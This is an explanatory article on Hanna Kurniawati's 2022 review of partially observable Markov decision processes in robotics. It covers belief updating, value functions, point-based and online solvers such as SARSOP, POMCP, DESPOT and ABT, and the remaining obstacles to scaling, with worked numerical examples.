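# Hanna Kurniawati's 2022 review "Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes and Robotics"

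## What does the review argue, and what is a POMDP?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent, such as a robot, that must choose one action after another when its actions do not always work as intended and its sensors do not reveal its exact situation. Operations researchers developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics later adopted it. It suits robots well because it uses probabilities to account for problems such as slipping wheels, camera errors and outdated maps. This thoroughness also makes the best course of action intractable to compute, so for a long time roboticists thought the framework impractical.

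Hanna Kurniawati, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, argues that this judgement is out of date. She grants that exact solutions remain intractable. But since the early 2000s, sampling-based approximate methods have found solutions good enough to make many robots substantially more robust, with a reasonable amount of computing. Her argument is that a robot can gain a good deal from accounting for its uncertainty when it plans, even if the plan is not optimal. She expects this to matter most where few courses of action succeed, as in cluttered or confined spaces.

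Kurniawati is a professor at the Australian National University, where she works on turning the theory of decisions under uncertainty into practical software for robots. She co-developed several of the solvers (solution algorithms) she reviews, including ABT and SARSOP. The SARSOP paper won the 2021 *Test of Time Award*, which the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) gives to influential older work.

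Kurniawati released the review as a preprint in July 2021. The finished article appeared in volume 5 of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* (2022), on pages 253–277. The free version of the article is her own manuscript, which includes a worked example of a robot on a grid that is not in the preprint.

### Why one best guess is not enough

The state is all the facts about the robot and its surroundings that matter to the task. A simple way to plan without knowing the state is to assume the most likely one and act on it. One of Kurniawati's examples shows the problem with this. A robot has to pick up an oil container and put it down somewhere else without knowing exactly how full it is. A nearly empty container moves easily and may fall over when the robot grips it from the side. If the robot's best guess is "half full", it may choose a grip that suits a half-full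 container but topples a nearly empty one, and it can't tell from the guess alone how likely that is. If the robot instead has a probability for each level of oil, it can weigh the chance of a spill against the extra time a slower grasp takes, or nudge the container first to see how it moves.

The underwater vehicle in her example has a similar difficulty with its own position. It must reach a given spot, but the currents that push it are not exactly known and its position estimates are very inaccurate. Several positions may fit the same sensor reading, so a single reading is not enough to determine where the vehicle is.

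A best guess with a margin of error does not always help either. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), from which Kurniawati takes much of her background, gives the example of a robot that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of an office building, on either the fourth floor or the seventh. A best guess that averaged the two would put the robot somewhere it almost certainly is not. The robot needs a probability for each possibility, and POMDP researchers call this set of probabilities a belief.

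### The six components

Kurniawati defines a POMDP by six components. Her example is a robot that crosses a *d* × *d* grid without GPS. It starts in cell (2,2) and has to reach cell (*d*,*d*) in the far corner.

- The state space *S* is the set of all possible states. On the grid, a state is just the cell that the robot occupies.
- The action space *A* is the set of things the robot can do, which on the grid means moving one cell North, South, East or West.
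- The observation space *O* is the set of things the sensors can report. Two beacons give the robot a rough distance when it is within one cell of them, and a sensor in the goal cell tells it for certain that it has arrived. Everywhere else it receives nothing.
- The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* takes the robot from state *s* to state *s*′. From (2,2), the action North leads to (2,3) with probability 0.8, but the robot may also drift to (3,3) or (1,3), each with probability 0.1.
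- The observation function *Z*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observation *o* once action *a* has brought the robot to state *s*′. In a cell next to a beacon, the robot gets the correct distance with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 a reading that puts it in the beacon's own cell.
- The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) scores action *a* in state *s*. Each move costs 1, a cell with an obstacle or bad terrain costs 10, and the goal pays 10.

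Writing out the functions in full for this grid requires large tables. The transition function alone takes four matrices, one per action, each *d*² by *d*². Many current solvers instead need only a simulator that randomly draws a next state, an observation and a reward with the right probabilities.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. In response to the concern that this is too restrictive for real robots, Kurniawati points out that the robot acts on its belief, which sums up the entire history of actions and observations. More exactly, as Kaelbling and colleagues put it, once the agent has computed its belief properly, no further detail about the past would give it more information about the present state. The restriction still applies to the transition and observation functions, though Kurniawati notes that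 a standard branch of control engineering accepts the same one. If a motor behaves differently after an hour's work, for example, the modeller has to include its temperature in the state, which makes the problem larger.

### Updating the belief

After each action and observation the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Write *b*(*s*) for the probability that the old belief gives to state *s*, and *b*′(*s*′) for the probability that the new belief gives to state *s*′. Then

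$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is a prediction that adds up all the ways the robot could have arrived in *s*′, each weighted by how probable its starting point was. The factor *Z* then raises or lowers the result according to how well *s*′ fits what the sensors reported. The denominator, *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*), is the overall probability of that report given the old belief and the action, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kurniawati's manuscript has a misprint in the numerator, where the sum runs over the new state *s*′. It should run over the previous state *s*, as it does in Kaelbling and colleagues.

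Take the grid robot, certain that it is in (2,2), and let it move North. On all but the smallest grids the beacons are too far away to help, so add an invented sensor, purely as an illustration. The sensor gives a reading that would turn up with probability 0.2 in cell (2,3), 0.8 in cell (3,3) and 0.1 in cell (1,3). (These need not add up to one, since they are the chances of the same reading in three different places.)

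| Cell | Probability after the move | Probability of the reading there | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| (3,3) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| (1,3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.25, the denominator, and dividing each product by 0.25 gives the last column. The most likely cell is (2,3) both before and after the reading, so a robot that kept only its best guess would have gained nothing from its sensor, even though the probability of (3,3) has more than tripled.

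An agent's belief about where it is can change even when it doesn't see its goal. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells, with the goal in the third, and an agent equally likely to be in any of the other three. The agent tries to move East, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it West, and it does not see the goal. The probability that it is in the first cell falls from a third to 0.10, while the probabilities for the second and fourth rise to 0.45 each.

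### What a belief is worth

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, and solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In the grid, the robot stays in the goal cell once it enters and receives a reward of 10 on every step from then on, so the total would grow without limit if rewards weren't discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, these rewards are worth 200 on arrival, and a robot that arrives sooner has a higher discounted total. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the factor as the chance that the task continues after each step.

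There are other objectives. The robot may have a fixed number of steps, in which case the best action can depend on how many remain, or it may have to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. Kurniawati concentrates on discounted reward over an unlimited future, for which the value of a belief under the best policy satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[ V^*(\tau(b,a,o)) \big] \Big]$$

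*V*\*(*b*) is the value of belief *b*. *R*(*b*, *a*) is the immediate reward for action *a*, averaged over the states weighted by their probabilities in *b*. *τ*(*b*, *a*, *o*) (tau) is the new belief the update formula gives after action *a* and observation *o*. 𝔼 is the average value of these new beliefs over everything the robot might observe next, with each observation weighted by its probability, *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*). "Max" means choosing the action that makes the total in the outer brackets largest. The equation defines the value of a belief by the values of the beliefs that could follow it, so a solver has to look ahead or improve its estimates repeatedly.

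Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a robot rewarded according to its belief cannot do well just by being optimistic, because the update formula determines its belief. They add that if the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities and the reward is a true expectation. A wrong model produces wrong beliefs and therefore wrong values.

Information has value even though no term in the equation rewards it directly, because the robot chooses its next action after seeing the next observation, and different observations can lead to different actions. A numerical example can start from the earlier belief of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, with some more invented details. The robot's route runs east. The cell east of (3,3) is a hazard with a penalty of 10, and a detour that is safe from all three cells lowers the reward by 2 compared with the direct route. The example ignores further motion errors.

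If the robot acts on its best guess, (2,3), it goes straight on and loses 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 on average. If it always takes the detour, it loses 2. Suppose it can first take a look that reveals its cell for certain. It then needs the detour only when it is in (3,3), so its average loss is 0.32 × 2 = 0.64, before counting any penalty for looking. That is 1.36 less than the better of the two blind choices, so the look is worth taking at a penalty of 1, even though it brings the robot no nearer to the goal, but not at a penalty of 2. Before the sensor reading, when the probability of (3,3) was only 0.1, going straight on would have lost 1 on average. A perfect look would have saved only 0.8, so it would not have been worth a penalty of 1.

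An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop gathering information. In a toy problem from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. After one noise, the opposite door still has a 15 per cent chance of hiding the tiger, so opening it would lose 6.5 points on average. After two noises from the same side, the tiger is on that side with a probability of about 0.97, and opening the opposite door gains about 6.7 points on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the noises from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If the agent's hearing is right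 only 65 per cent of the time, the lead has to be five.

Kurniawati's argument that POMDPs make robots robust depends on this property. Programmers don't have to tell the robot to stop and look when it is lost, because a good policy includes such actions whenever they increase the expected total reward. The policy can also include single actions that both gather information and advance the task.

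### Planning before or during operation

A robot can get its policy in two ways. An offline solver, such as SARSOP, computes the policy before the robot starts. The robot then only has to update its belief and look up the matching action. An online solver, such as ABT, plans between actions. It finds a good action for the current belief alone, the robot carries out that action and updates its belief, and the solver plans again.

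Offline solvers can plan for hours because they run before the robot acts, but they must store a policy that covers many beliefs, and Kurniawati names memory as a major obstacle to using them on larger problems. Online solvers need much less memory but have very little time to plan, often only the gap between one action and the next. Neither kind can consider every possible belief. On a 10-by-10 grid, a belief is a list of 100 probabilities, and there are infinitely many such lists.

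## Why were POMDPs thought impractical, and what did sampling change?

The probabilities in a belief over *n* states add up to one, so any *n* − 1 of them determine the last. Beliefs therefore fill a continuous space of *n* − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two states, a triangle for three, and a 99-dimensional space for a 10-by-10 grid. This growth in dimensions is the first of the five obstacles Kurniawati names, and researchers call it the curse of dimensionality. Even if the probabilities were limited to multiples of 0.1, there would be 11 possible beliefs over two states, about 636 million over 30, and about 43 trillion over 100.

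The difficulty is planning, not updating the belief. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, point out that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, but computing optimal policies seemed out of reach for problems with more than a few dozen states. According to Kurniawati, most benchmark problems had fewer than 30 states, and the best algorithms took many hours to solve them.

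### The hardness results

Kurniawati cites a proof that finding the optimal solution to a POMDP is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem. The difficulty comes from the hidden state. Spaan (2012) notes in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that if the robot could always see its state, the problem would be in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

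The PSPACE result applies to plans of limited length. For plans of unlimited length, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy exceeds a given value. This matters less when rewards are discounted, because a solver given enough time can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by planning enough steps ahead.

Kurniawati replies that planning for robots under uncertainty is hard whether or not it is formulated as a POMDP. Moving a point through three-dimensional space with uncertain control and localization is already PSPACE-hard. If the robot is compliant, meaning it slides along an obstacle when commanded to move through it, the problem is NEXP-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

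This is a good answer to anyone who blames the POMDP notation for the difficulty. But roboticists who avoided POMDPs mostly solved an easier problem that left out part of the uncertainty, and we can't tell from the hardness results whether that was a poor trade-off. The results also describe the worst case, and a particular robot's task may be much easier.

### Planning from a sample of beliefs

The solvers in the review differ in many details, but Kurniawati reduces most of them to one procedure:

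1. Start a belief tree with a single known initial belief, *b*₀.
2. Choose a belief in the tree, an action and an observation, and add the belief that results from them.
3. Estimate the value of the new belief, often with a rule of thumb.
4. Carry out backups, which revise the values of earlier beliefs using the values of the beliefs that can follow them.
5. Repeat until the time runs out.

Some solvers also keep an upper and a lower bound on the value of *b*₀ and can stop when the two are close enough. Kurniawati says that on most realistic robot problems, time runs out before the bounds get that close. The robot can still use the result, because most of these solvers have some policy available whenever they stop.

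The procedure gives up exact optimality and plans only for a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach from *b*₀. The policy still assigns an action to any other belief, but that action may be poor. Spaan explains that point-based methods, the offline solvers of this kind, assume that a policy computed at the sampled beliefs will also do well between and around them. Whether it does depends on the problem and the sample.

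### Alpha-vectors and the backup

Offline solvers usually store a policy as a set of α-vectors. Each vector corresponds to one conditional plan, such as "look, then take the detour if necessary", and lists the plan's expected total reward from each state. To get the plan's value at a belief, the solver multiplies each entry by the probability of its state and adds up the results.

The earlier example of the robot near a hazard gives three short vectors, if looking costs 1:

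| Plan | In (2,3) | In (3,3) | In (1,3) | Value at belief 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 0 | −10 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Take the detour | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Look, then choose | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.64 |

Looking is the best plan when the probability of (3,3) is between 0.125 and 0.5. Below that range the robot should go straight on, and above it, take the detour without looking. On a graph of value against this probability, each plan is a straight line, and the highest line at each point gives the best value. A few vectors can therefore give a value and an action for infinitely many beliefs.

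A point-based backup computes one new vector for one belief *b*. Let Γ (capital gamma) be the solver's current set of vectors. The full calculation, as Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, in *SARSOP* (2008), give it, is

$$\alpha_{a,o} = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \Gamma}\; \alpha \cdot \tau(b,a,o)$$

$$\alpha_a(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o \in O}\sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\, Z(s',a,o)\, \alpha_{a,o}(s')$$

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\alpha_a,\; a \in A}\; \alpha_a \cdot b$$

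The first line finds the best existing plan for the belief that would follow each action and observation. The second builds a longer plan for each action and computes its value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of those follow-up plans. The third keeps the plan that is best at *b*. Kurniawati's review prints a shorter version that sums the follow-up vectors without *γ*, *T* or *Z*. Taken literally, that version would treat every possible observation as certain to occur.

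The tiger problem shows the calculation at work. Suppose the agent has heard one noise from the left, so it gives the left door a probability of 0.85. Γ holds one vector for each single action, with the entry for "tiger on the left" first: (−1, −1) for listening, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (10, −100) for opening the right. If the agent listens and hears the left side again, opening the right door is the best follow-up. If it hears the right side, the odds are even and the best follow-up is to listen. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new vector's entries are

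- tiger on the left: −1 + 0.95 × (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1) ≈ 6.93
- tiger on the right: −1 + 0.95 × (−0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1) ≈ −16.06

At the current belief, this plan is worth 0.85 × 6.93 − 0.15 × 16.06, or about 3.5. Opening the right-hand door immediately would lose 6.5 on average, so the solver keeps the plan that begins with listening.

An exact solver has to find the best vectors for all beliefs at once. In the simplest version, it combines every action with every way of assigning an existing vector to each observation, which produces |*A*| × |Γ|^|*O*| new vectors. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, 3 vectors become 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million, unless the solver discards the useless ones at each step. Checking for useless vectors also takes a lot of computation. A point-based solver avoids this growth because it keeps at most one vector for each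 belief in its sample.

Pineau and colleagues also prove a limit on the error this causes. If no reachable belief is further than *δ* from a sampled one (adding up the differences between their probabilities), the value is wrong by at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *R*max and *R*min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. The guarantee is weak in practice. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −10 and 10, the limit is 8,000*δ*, so guaranteeing an error below 1 would require a sampled belief within about 0.000125 of every reachable one. The case for these solvers therefore has to come from experiments.

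### Which beliefs to sample

Kurniawati and her SARSOP co-authors give theoretical reasons why the choice of beliefs matters so much. They measure the size of a set of beliefs by how many small balls are needed to cover it. If a few balls cover every belief the robot can reach, a solver can find a nearly optimal value efficiently. If a few balls are only enough to cover the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach, finding a nearly optimal value is still NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely. A solver can do it efficiently if it is given the centres of those balls, so most of the difficulty is in finding out which beliefs an optimal policy would reach.

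*Point-based value iteration* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) presents PBVI, a solver whose sample covers the reachable beliefs fairly evenly, including many that no good policy would lead to. PBVI starts with *b*₀ and repeatedly enlarges this set of beliefs. For every belief already in the set, it simulates each action once and keeps the resulting belief furthest from the rest of the set. It then backs up all the beliefs together.

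HSVI2, the second version of heuristic search value iteration, concentrates on beliefs where its estimates are still uncertain. It maintains an upper and a lower bound on the value of every belief (Smith and Simmons, 2005, *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*). From *b*₀, the solver follows a single path down the tree, always taking the action with the highest upper bound. If the action is worse than its upper bound suggested, the bound falls and the solver tries another action next time. At each step, the solver also picks the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, accounting for the observation's probability. It then backs up the beliefs along the path in reverse order.

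SARSOP uses the same rules for choosing actions and observations, but is designed to stay near the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. These beliefs aren't known in advance, so SARSOP predicts a new belief's value from the average value of similar beliefs it has already evaluated. It goes deeper than usual only if the prediction suggests this would improve the policy at *b*₀. When the bounds show that one action is worse than another, SARSOP removes every belief that follows from the worse action. It also removes α-vectors that are no longer best at or near any remaining belief, which makes later backups faster.

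### Fifty hours, two hours, six seconds

Kurniawati illustrates the progress with the Tag problem, in which a robot has to catch a moving target on a map of 29 cells. The robot can observe its own position but detects the target only when they share a cell. At each step the target moves away with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, 10 for catching the target, and −10 for trying to catch it in the wrong cell. The problem has 870 states, and a single exact update could produce more than 10²⁰ vectors.

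By Kurniawati's figures, PBVI took about 50 hours on Tag, HSVI2 found a better policy in 2 hours, and SARSOP found a still better one in 6 seconds. She compares Tag's 870 states with the 30 typical of earlier problems, which slightly exaggerates the increase in size. The PBVI paper also reports results on an established maze problem with 92 states, and it describes Tag as an order of magnitude larger than most earlier problems.

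The 50 hours is not directly comparable with the later times, partly because the computers differed. Pineau and colleagues warned in 2003 that times from different computers were "approximate at best", and Smith and Simmons, who ran HSVI2 on a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4, called such comparisons only rough. The code had also improved. The first version of HSVI, from *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004), had already done significantly better on Tag than any earlier solver. For HSVI2, Smith and Simmons replaced an unsuitable software package and made lower-bound updates about 50 times faster. Computing only the relevant entries of each vector made them about five times faster again, and an approximation that avoided a costly optimization step made upper-bound updates about 100 times faster. None of these gains, all measured on Tag, came from choosing better beliefs.

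The comparison between 2 hours and 6 seconds is much fairer. Both figures come from the SARSOP paper, which tested the two solvers on the same 2.66 GHz computer and used the latest, highly optimized release of HSVI2. But 2 hours was the time limit, and the paper reports HSVI2's result on Tag only after 6 seconds and after 2 hours. Its policy earned −7.43 on average at 6 seconds and −6.40 at 2 hours, while SARSOP's earned −6.13 at 6 seconds. HSVI2 might have reached −6.40 long before the time limit. Still, it did not match SARSOP's policy within the limit, and the difference is larger than the statistical error.

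Tag was also SARSOP's most impressive result of the six problems in that paper:

| Problem | States | SARSOP: time (s) | SARSOP: reward | HSVI2: time (s) | HSVI2: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 6 | −6.13 | 7,200 | −6.40 |
| Grasping | 1,253 | 8 | 320.00 | 60 | 319.88 |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 | 722.59 | 720 | 721.45 |
| Homecare | 5,408 | 960 | 16.86 | 2,880 | 16.88 |
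| Rock Sample | 12,545 | 400 | 21.27 | 250 | 21.27 |
| Integrated exploration | 15,517 | 5,400 | 1.58 million | 7,200 | 1.43 million |

SARSOP was 3 to 10 times faster than HSVI2 at reaching about the same reward on three problems. It was slower on Rock Sample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks. Kurniawati and colleagues attribute this to HSVI2 computing only some entries of each vector. Without this shortcut, HSVI2 reached a reward of only 18.98 after 400 seconds.

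Kurniawati cites the progress from PBVI to SARSOP as evidence of how much a solver can gain from changing only how it samples beliefs. The Tag times alone can't establish this, because the software and sometimes the hardware also changed, and SARSOP discards more vectors. An experiment in Pineau and colleagues' 2006 article provides better evidence because it compared five ways of choosing beliefs within PBVI. When PBVI picked beliefs at random from the whole space, its policy for Tag did not improve even with more than 4,000 beliefs. With the best of the five methods, performance levelled off at about 250 beliefs.

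### Planning only for the current belief

Offline solvers that represent a policy with α-vectors need one entry per state in every vector, and the computation needed to update a vector grows with the square of the number of states. Smith and Simmons solved a version of Rock Sample with more than 100,000 states, but estimated that HSVI2 would run out of memory on a problem 5 to 10 times larger. Online solvers don't store such a policy. Many of them represent a belief as particles, which are sampled states, with likely states appearing more often. The robot therefore doesn't have to list all the states, and the state space can even be continuous. However, unlikely states can drop out. With 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 1 in 2,000 will be missing about 60 per cent of the time, which could matter if that state is dangerous.

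POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) builds its belief tree by simulation. It draws a state from the particles and follows it down the tree, using a simulator to generate each step. When the simulation reaches a new belief, POMCP estimates the belief's value with a simple default policy. It then updates the average result of each action along the path and starts again from the top. To choose an action during a simulation, it uses a rule called an upper confidence bound, which in its standard form selects the action with the highest score

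$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations that leads to a belief, *Q*(*h*, *a*) is the average result of action *a* so far, *N*(*h*) counts the visits to the belief, *N*(*h*, *a*) counts the trials of the action, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. If *c* is 2, an action with an average of 5 over ten trials scores about 6.0, and one with an average of 4 over two trials scores about 6.2, so POMCP tries the second action next. As the trials add up, the bonus shrinks and the averages determine the choice. In Kurniawati's account, POMCP begins a new tree once the robot has acted and updated its particles.

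DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) limits how many observations it considers. It draws a fixed number of scenarios, each with a starting state and a set of random outcomes that determine in advance the result of every sequence of actions. It tries every action in every scenario, but adds to its search tree only the observations that occur.

With 4 actions and 10 observations, each belief in a full tree has 40 successors, so the fifth level holds 102.4 million beliefs (40⁵). With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most 512,000 at that level (4⁵ × 500), 200 times fewer. DESPOT's tree becomes smaller at the third level, where a full tree has 64,000 beliefs and DESPOT's has at most 32,000. DESPOT still has to try every action, so Kurniawati recommends it over POMCP for problems with fairly few actions and many observations.

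A policy that does well in 500 scenarios may do so partly by luck. *DESPOT* (2016) deals with this through regularization, penalizing large policies because they are more likely to fit chance features of the sample. In the paper's experiments, the penalty helped when such overfitting occurred. Theory also supports the method's small trees, because a tree much smaller than the full one is enough to find a nearly optimal policy when a compact one exists.

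ABT (adaptive belief tree) simulates much as POMCP does, but after each simulation it backs up values from the end of the path to the root of the tree, so the next simulation starts from better estimates. It also reuses the tree from previous steps and the values of nearby beliefs. Kurniawati, one of its developers, reports that ABT finds good policies much faster than POMCP when similar beliefs call for similar actions, which she says is common in robotics. Reuse also helps when the model changes during operation, for example because an obstacle has moved. If the change is gradual, much of the old tree remains useful and ABT only has to revise the rest.

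## Which other obstacles does the review name, and how far have they been overcome?

Particles and sampled beliefs mainly help with large state spaces. Kurniawati names four other obstacles: tasks that require planning many steps ahead, sensors with too many possible readings, robots with too many possible actions, and motion that is slow to simulate. Much of the recent progress on these comes from her own group, which has concentrated on long planning horizons and large action spaces.

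### Long planning horizons

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps a solver considers, which researchers call the curse of history. According to Kurniawati, robots can easily need to look 30 steps ahead or more. Over 30 steps, a robot with 4 actions has 4³⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible action sequences. If every action can also lead to two different observations, there are 8³⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷, possible histories. Sampling helps because a solver that considers fewer beliefs can look further ahead, but Kurniawati says this is often not enough.

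The usual remedy is to use macro-actions, which are sequences of actions or small sub-policies that the solver treats as single choices. If a robot has 20 macro-actions of ten steps each, three choices cover 30 steps, and there are only 20³, or 8,000, combinations.

The best of the original sequences is very unlikely to be among those 8,000. This hardly matters if one of the 8,000 is nearly as good, but the 20 macro-actions may all leave out something the task requires, such as a detour to a landmark. A fixed sequence also can't respond to what the robot observes on the way. In the earlier hazard example, a macro-action that goes straight for ten steps would take the robot into the hazard even if a sensor had just detected it. A sub-policy can respond, but someone has to design it or find a way to generate it.

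Early methods relied on people to choose subgoals or stopping conditions. An offline method that Kurniawati and three co-authors published in 2011 instead samples "milestone" states, favouring those with high rewards or useful observations. It connects them with action sequences that would work if every action succeeded, and uses these sequences to decide which beliefs to sample. In 2020, Genevieve Flaspohler, Nicholas Roy and John Fisher built macro-actions from sequences during which the robot loses little by ignoring observations, and proved a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be.

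*Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes online solvers as tending to perform poorly beyond about 15 steps.

### Large observation spaces

Cameras, lasers and torque sensors produce readings with a huge or continuous range of values. Dividing the range into equal intervals often works badly, because narrow intervals make the solver spend time on differences that don't matter, and wide ones may lump together readings that call for different actions.

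Leaving the readings ungrouped works no better for a solver such as POMCP, which builds each belief from simulations that share the same actions and observations. When readings are continuous, practically no two simulations match, so each new belief contains a single particle. The solver then plans as if the robot were about to learn its exact state, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

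POMCPOW, an extension of POMCP, limits how many observations can follow each action in the tree. It adds a new observation only while there are fewer than *kN*^*α*, where *N* is the number of times it has tried the action and *k* and *α* are constants. With *k* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, an action has about 10 observations after 100 trials and 100 after 10,000. Otherwise, POMCPOW reuses an existing observation and weights each particle by the probability of that observation given the particle's state. It must therefore be able to calculate this probability, whereas POMCP only needs a simulator.

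LABECOP, which Kurniawati's group introduced in 2021, stores complete simulated episodes without grouping observations or assigning the episodes to beliefs. When the robot receives a real observation, LABECOP weights each episode by how well it fits that observation and estimates each action's value from the weighted average of the episodes' rewards.

Kurniawati gives no figure for how large an observation space these methods can handle, but newer work has handled camera images. In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a simulated four-legged robot navigate using colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. The probability of such an image is hard to write down, so they trained a neural network to score how well an observation fits a state, and used the scores to weight the particles. The robot reached its goal in 84 to 98 per cent of runs across five arrangements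 of walls, although the training data came from only two of them. In another task, a physical robot planned with 36 laser distance readings and succeeded in all 10 runs.

Many planners still use a simple grid. The planner in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) steers a robot through a crowd to intercept a moving target. It rounds all observed positions to the nearest 2 metres because its version of DESPOT requires discrete observations.

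### Dynamics that are slow to simulate

Most solvers assume that simulating one step takes almost no time. With a second to plan, a solver can simulate about 33,000 futures of 30 steps each if a step takes a microsecond, but only 33 if it takes a millisecond. Steps can be slow to simulate when the robot's motion follows non-linear equations with no exact solution, because the computer has to solve them numerically each time. Kurniawati says robots often need models this detailed for fine movements, such as opening screws, or when they operate near their physical limits, as in car racing.

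A common shortcut is linearisation, which replaces the equations with a straight-line approximation around the expected motion. It is fast, but Kurniawati notes that it does not always work. Another method switches between several simpler models of the motion.

Her own group used multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many cheap, rough simulations with a few accurate ones. In its simplest form, it relies on the identity

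$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accurate}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{rough}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{accurate} - \text{rough}]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose 10,000 rough simulations give an average reward of 10. The solver then runs 100 pairs, each with one rough and one accurate simulation that share the same random disturbances, and the accurate ones come out 0.5 lower on average. The estimate is 9.5. If the two simulators mostly agree, the differences vary little and 100 pairs are enough. If they often disagree, for instance about whether the robot hits something, the solver needs many more accurate runs and loses much of the saving.

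VOiLA replaces the slow simulator with neural networks during planning. Hoerger and his co-authors first collected 50,000 transitions from a detailed simulator and trained a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to reproduce them. Diffusion models are slow because they produce each sample in many small steps, so they trained a smaller network to imitate the result in one step. The abstract gives the speedup as up to nearly a thousandfold. For the four-legged robot it was about a hundredfold, from 8,200 next states per second with the diffusion model to 860,000 with the smaller network. The gain over the original simulator may be larger, since collecting the training data, including camera images, took 2,194 seconds, or about 23 transitions per second. But the planner now depends on how accurately the networks imitate the simulator, and VOiLA still works only with discrete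 actions, of which the four-legged robot had six.

### Large action spaces

Most of the solvers in the review work well only with about 100 discrete actions or fewer. They find the best action by evaluating every one, and each evaluation requires many simulations. A robot that can choose any steering angle or joint speed has infinitely many actions.

Some solvers evaluate only a random subset of actions. GPS-ABT, an extension of ABT, uses a pattern search, which tries actions around the best one so far and takes smaller steps when none of them is better. It does not scale well beyond four continuous dimensions. Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next action to test. Researchers had demonstrated methods based on it only in fewer than four dimensions, and POMCPOW only in one. Robot arms commonly have six or seven joints. A different approach had worked on a six-jointed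 arm, but it assumes that the motion is linear and that beliefs follow a normal distribution.

Kurniawati points out that a large set of discrete actions can be even harder to search than a continuous range. Similar steering angles probably have similar results, but there may be no comparable way to tell which of a million stock orders are alike. Even so, a method from her group that samples actions in two stages performed well on a logistics problem with up to a million actions, so the number of actions alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

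### Planning from a reference policy

In 2023, Kurniawati's group proposed a way to avoid evaluating every action. The user supplies a reference policy, which gives each action a probability at each belief. The solver then looks for a policy that earns a high reward without departing too far from the reference. In the version that later solvers use, the value of a belief is

$$\mathcal{V}(b) = \max_{\pi}\left[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid b)\, Q(b,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi)\right]$$

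*Q*(*b*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* and continuing under the same objective. π̄ is the reference policy, and π is the policy the solver is looking for. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ. A larger *η* (eta) makes the penalty weaker.

This maximum has an exact formula:

$$\mathcal{V}(b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{a}\bar\pi(a \mid b)\,e^{\eta Q(b,a)}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid b) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid b)\,e^{\eta Q(b,a)}$$

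The sum is an average over actions drawn from the reference policy, so a solver can estimate it from a sample of actions and no longer has to search through all of them for the best one.

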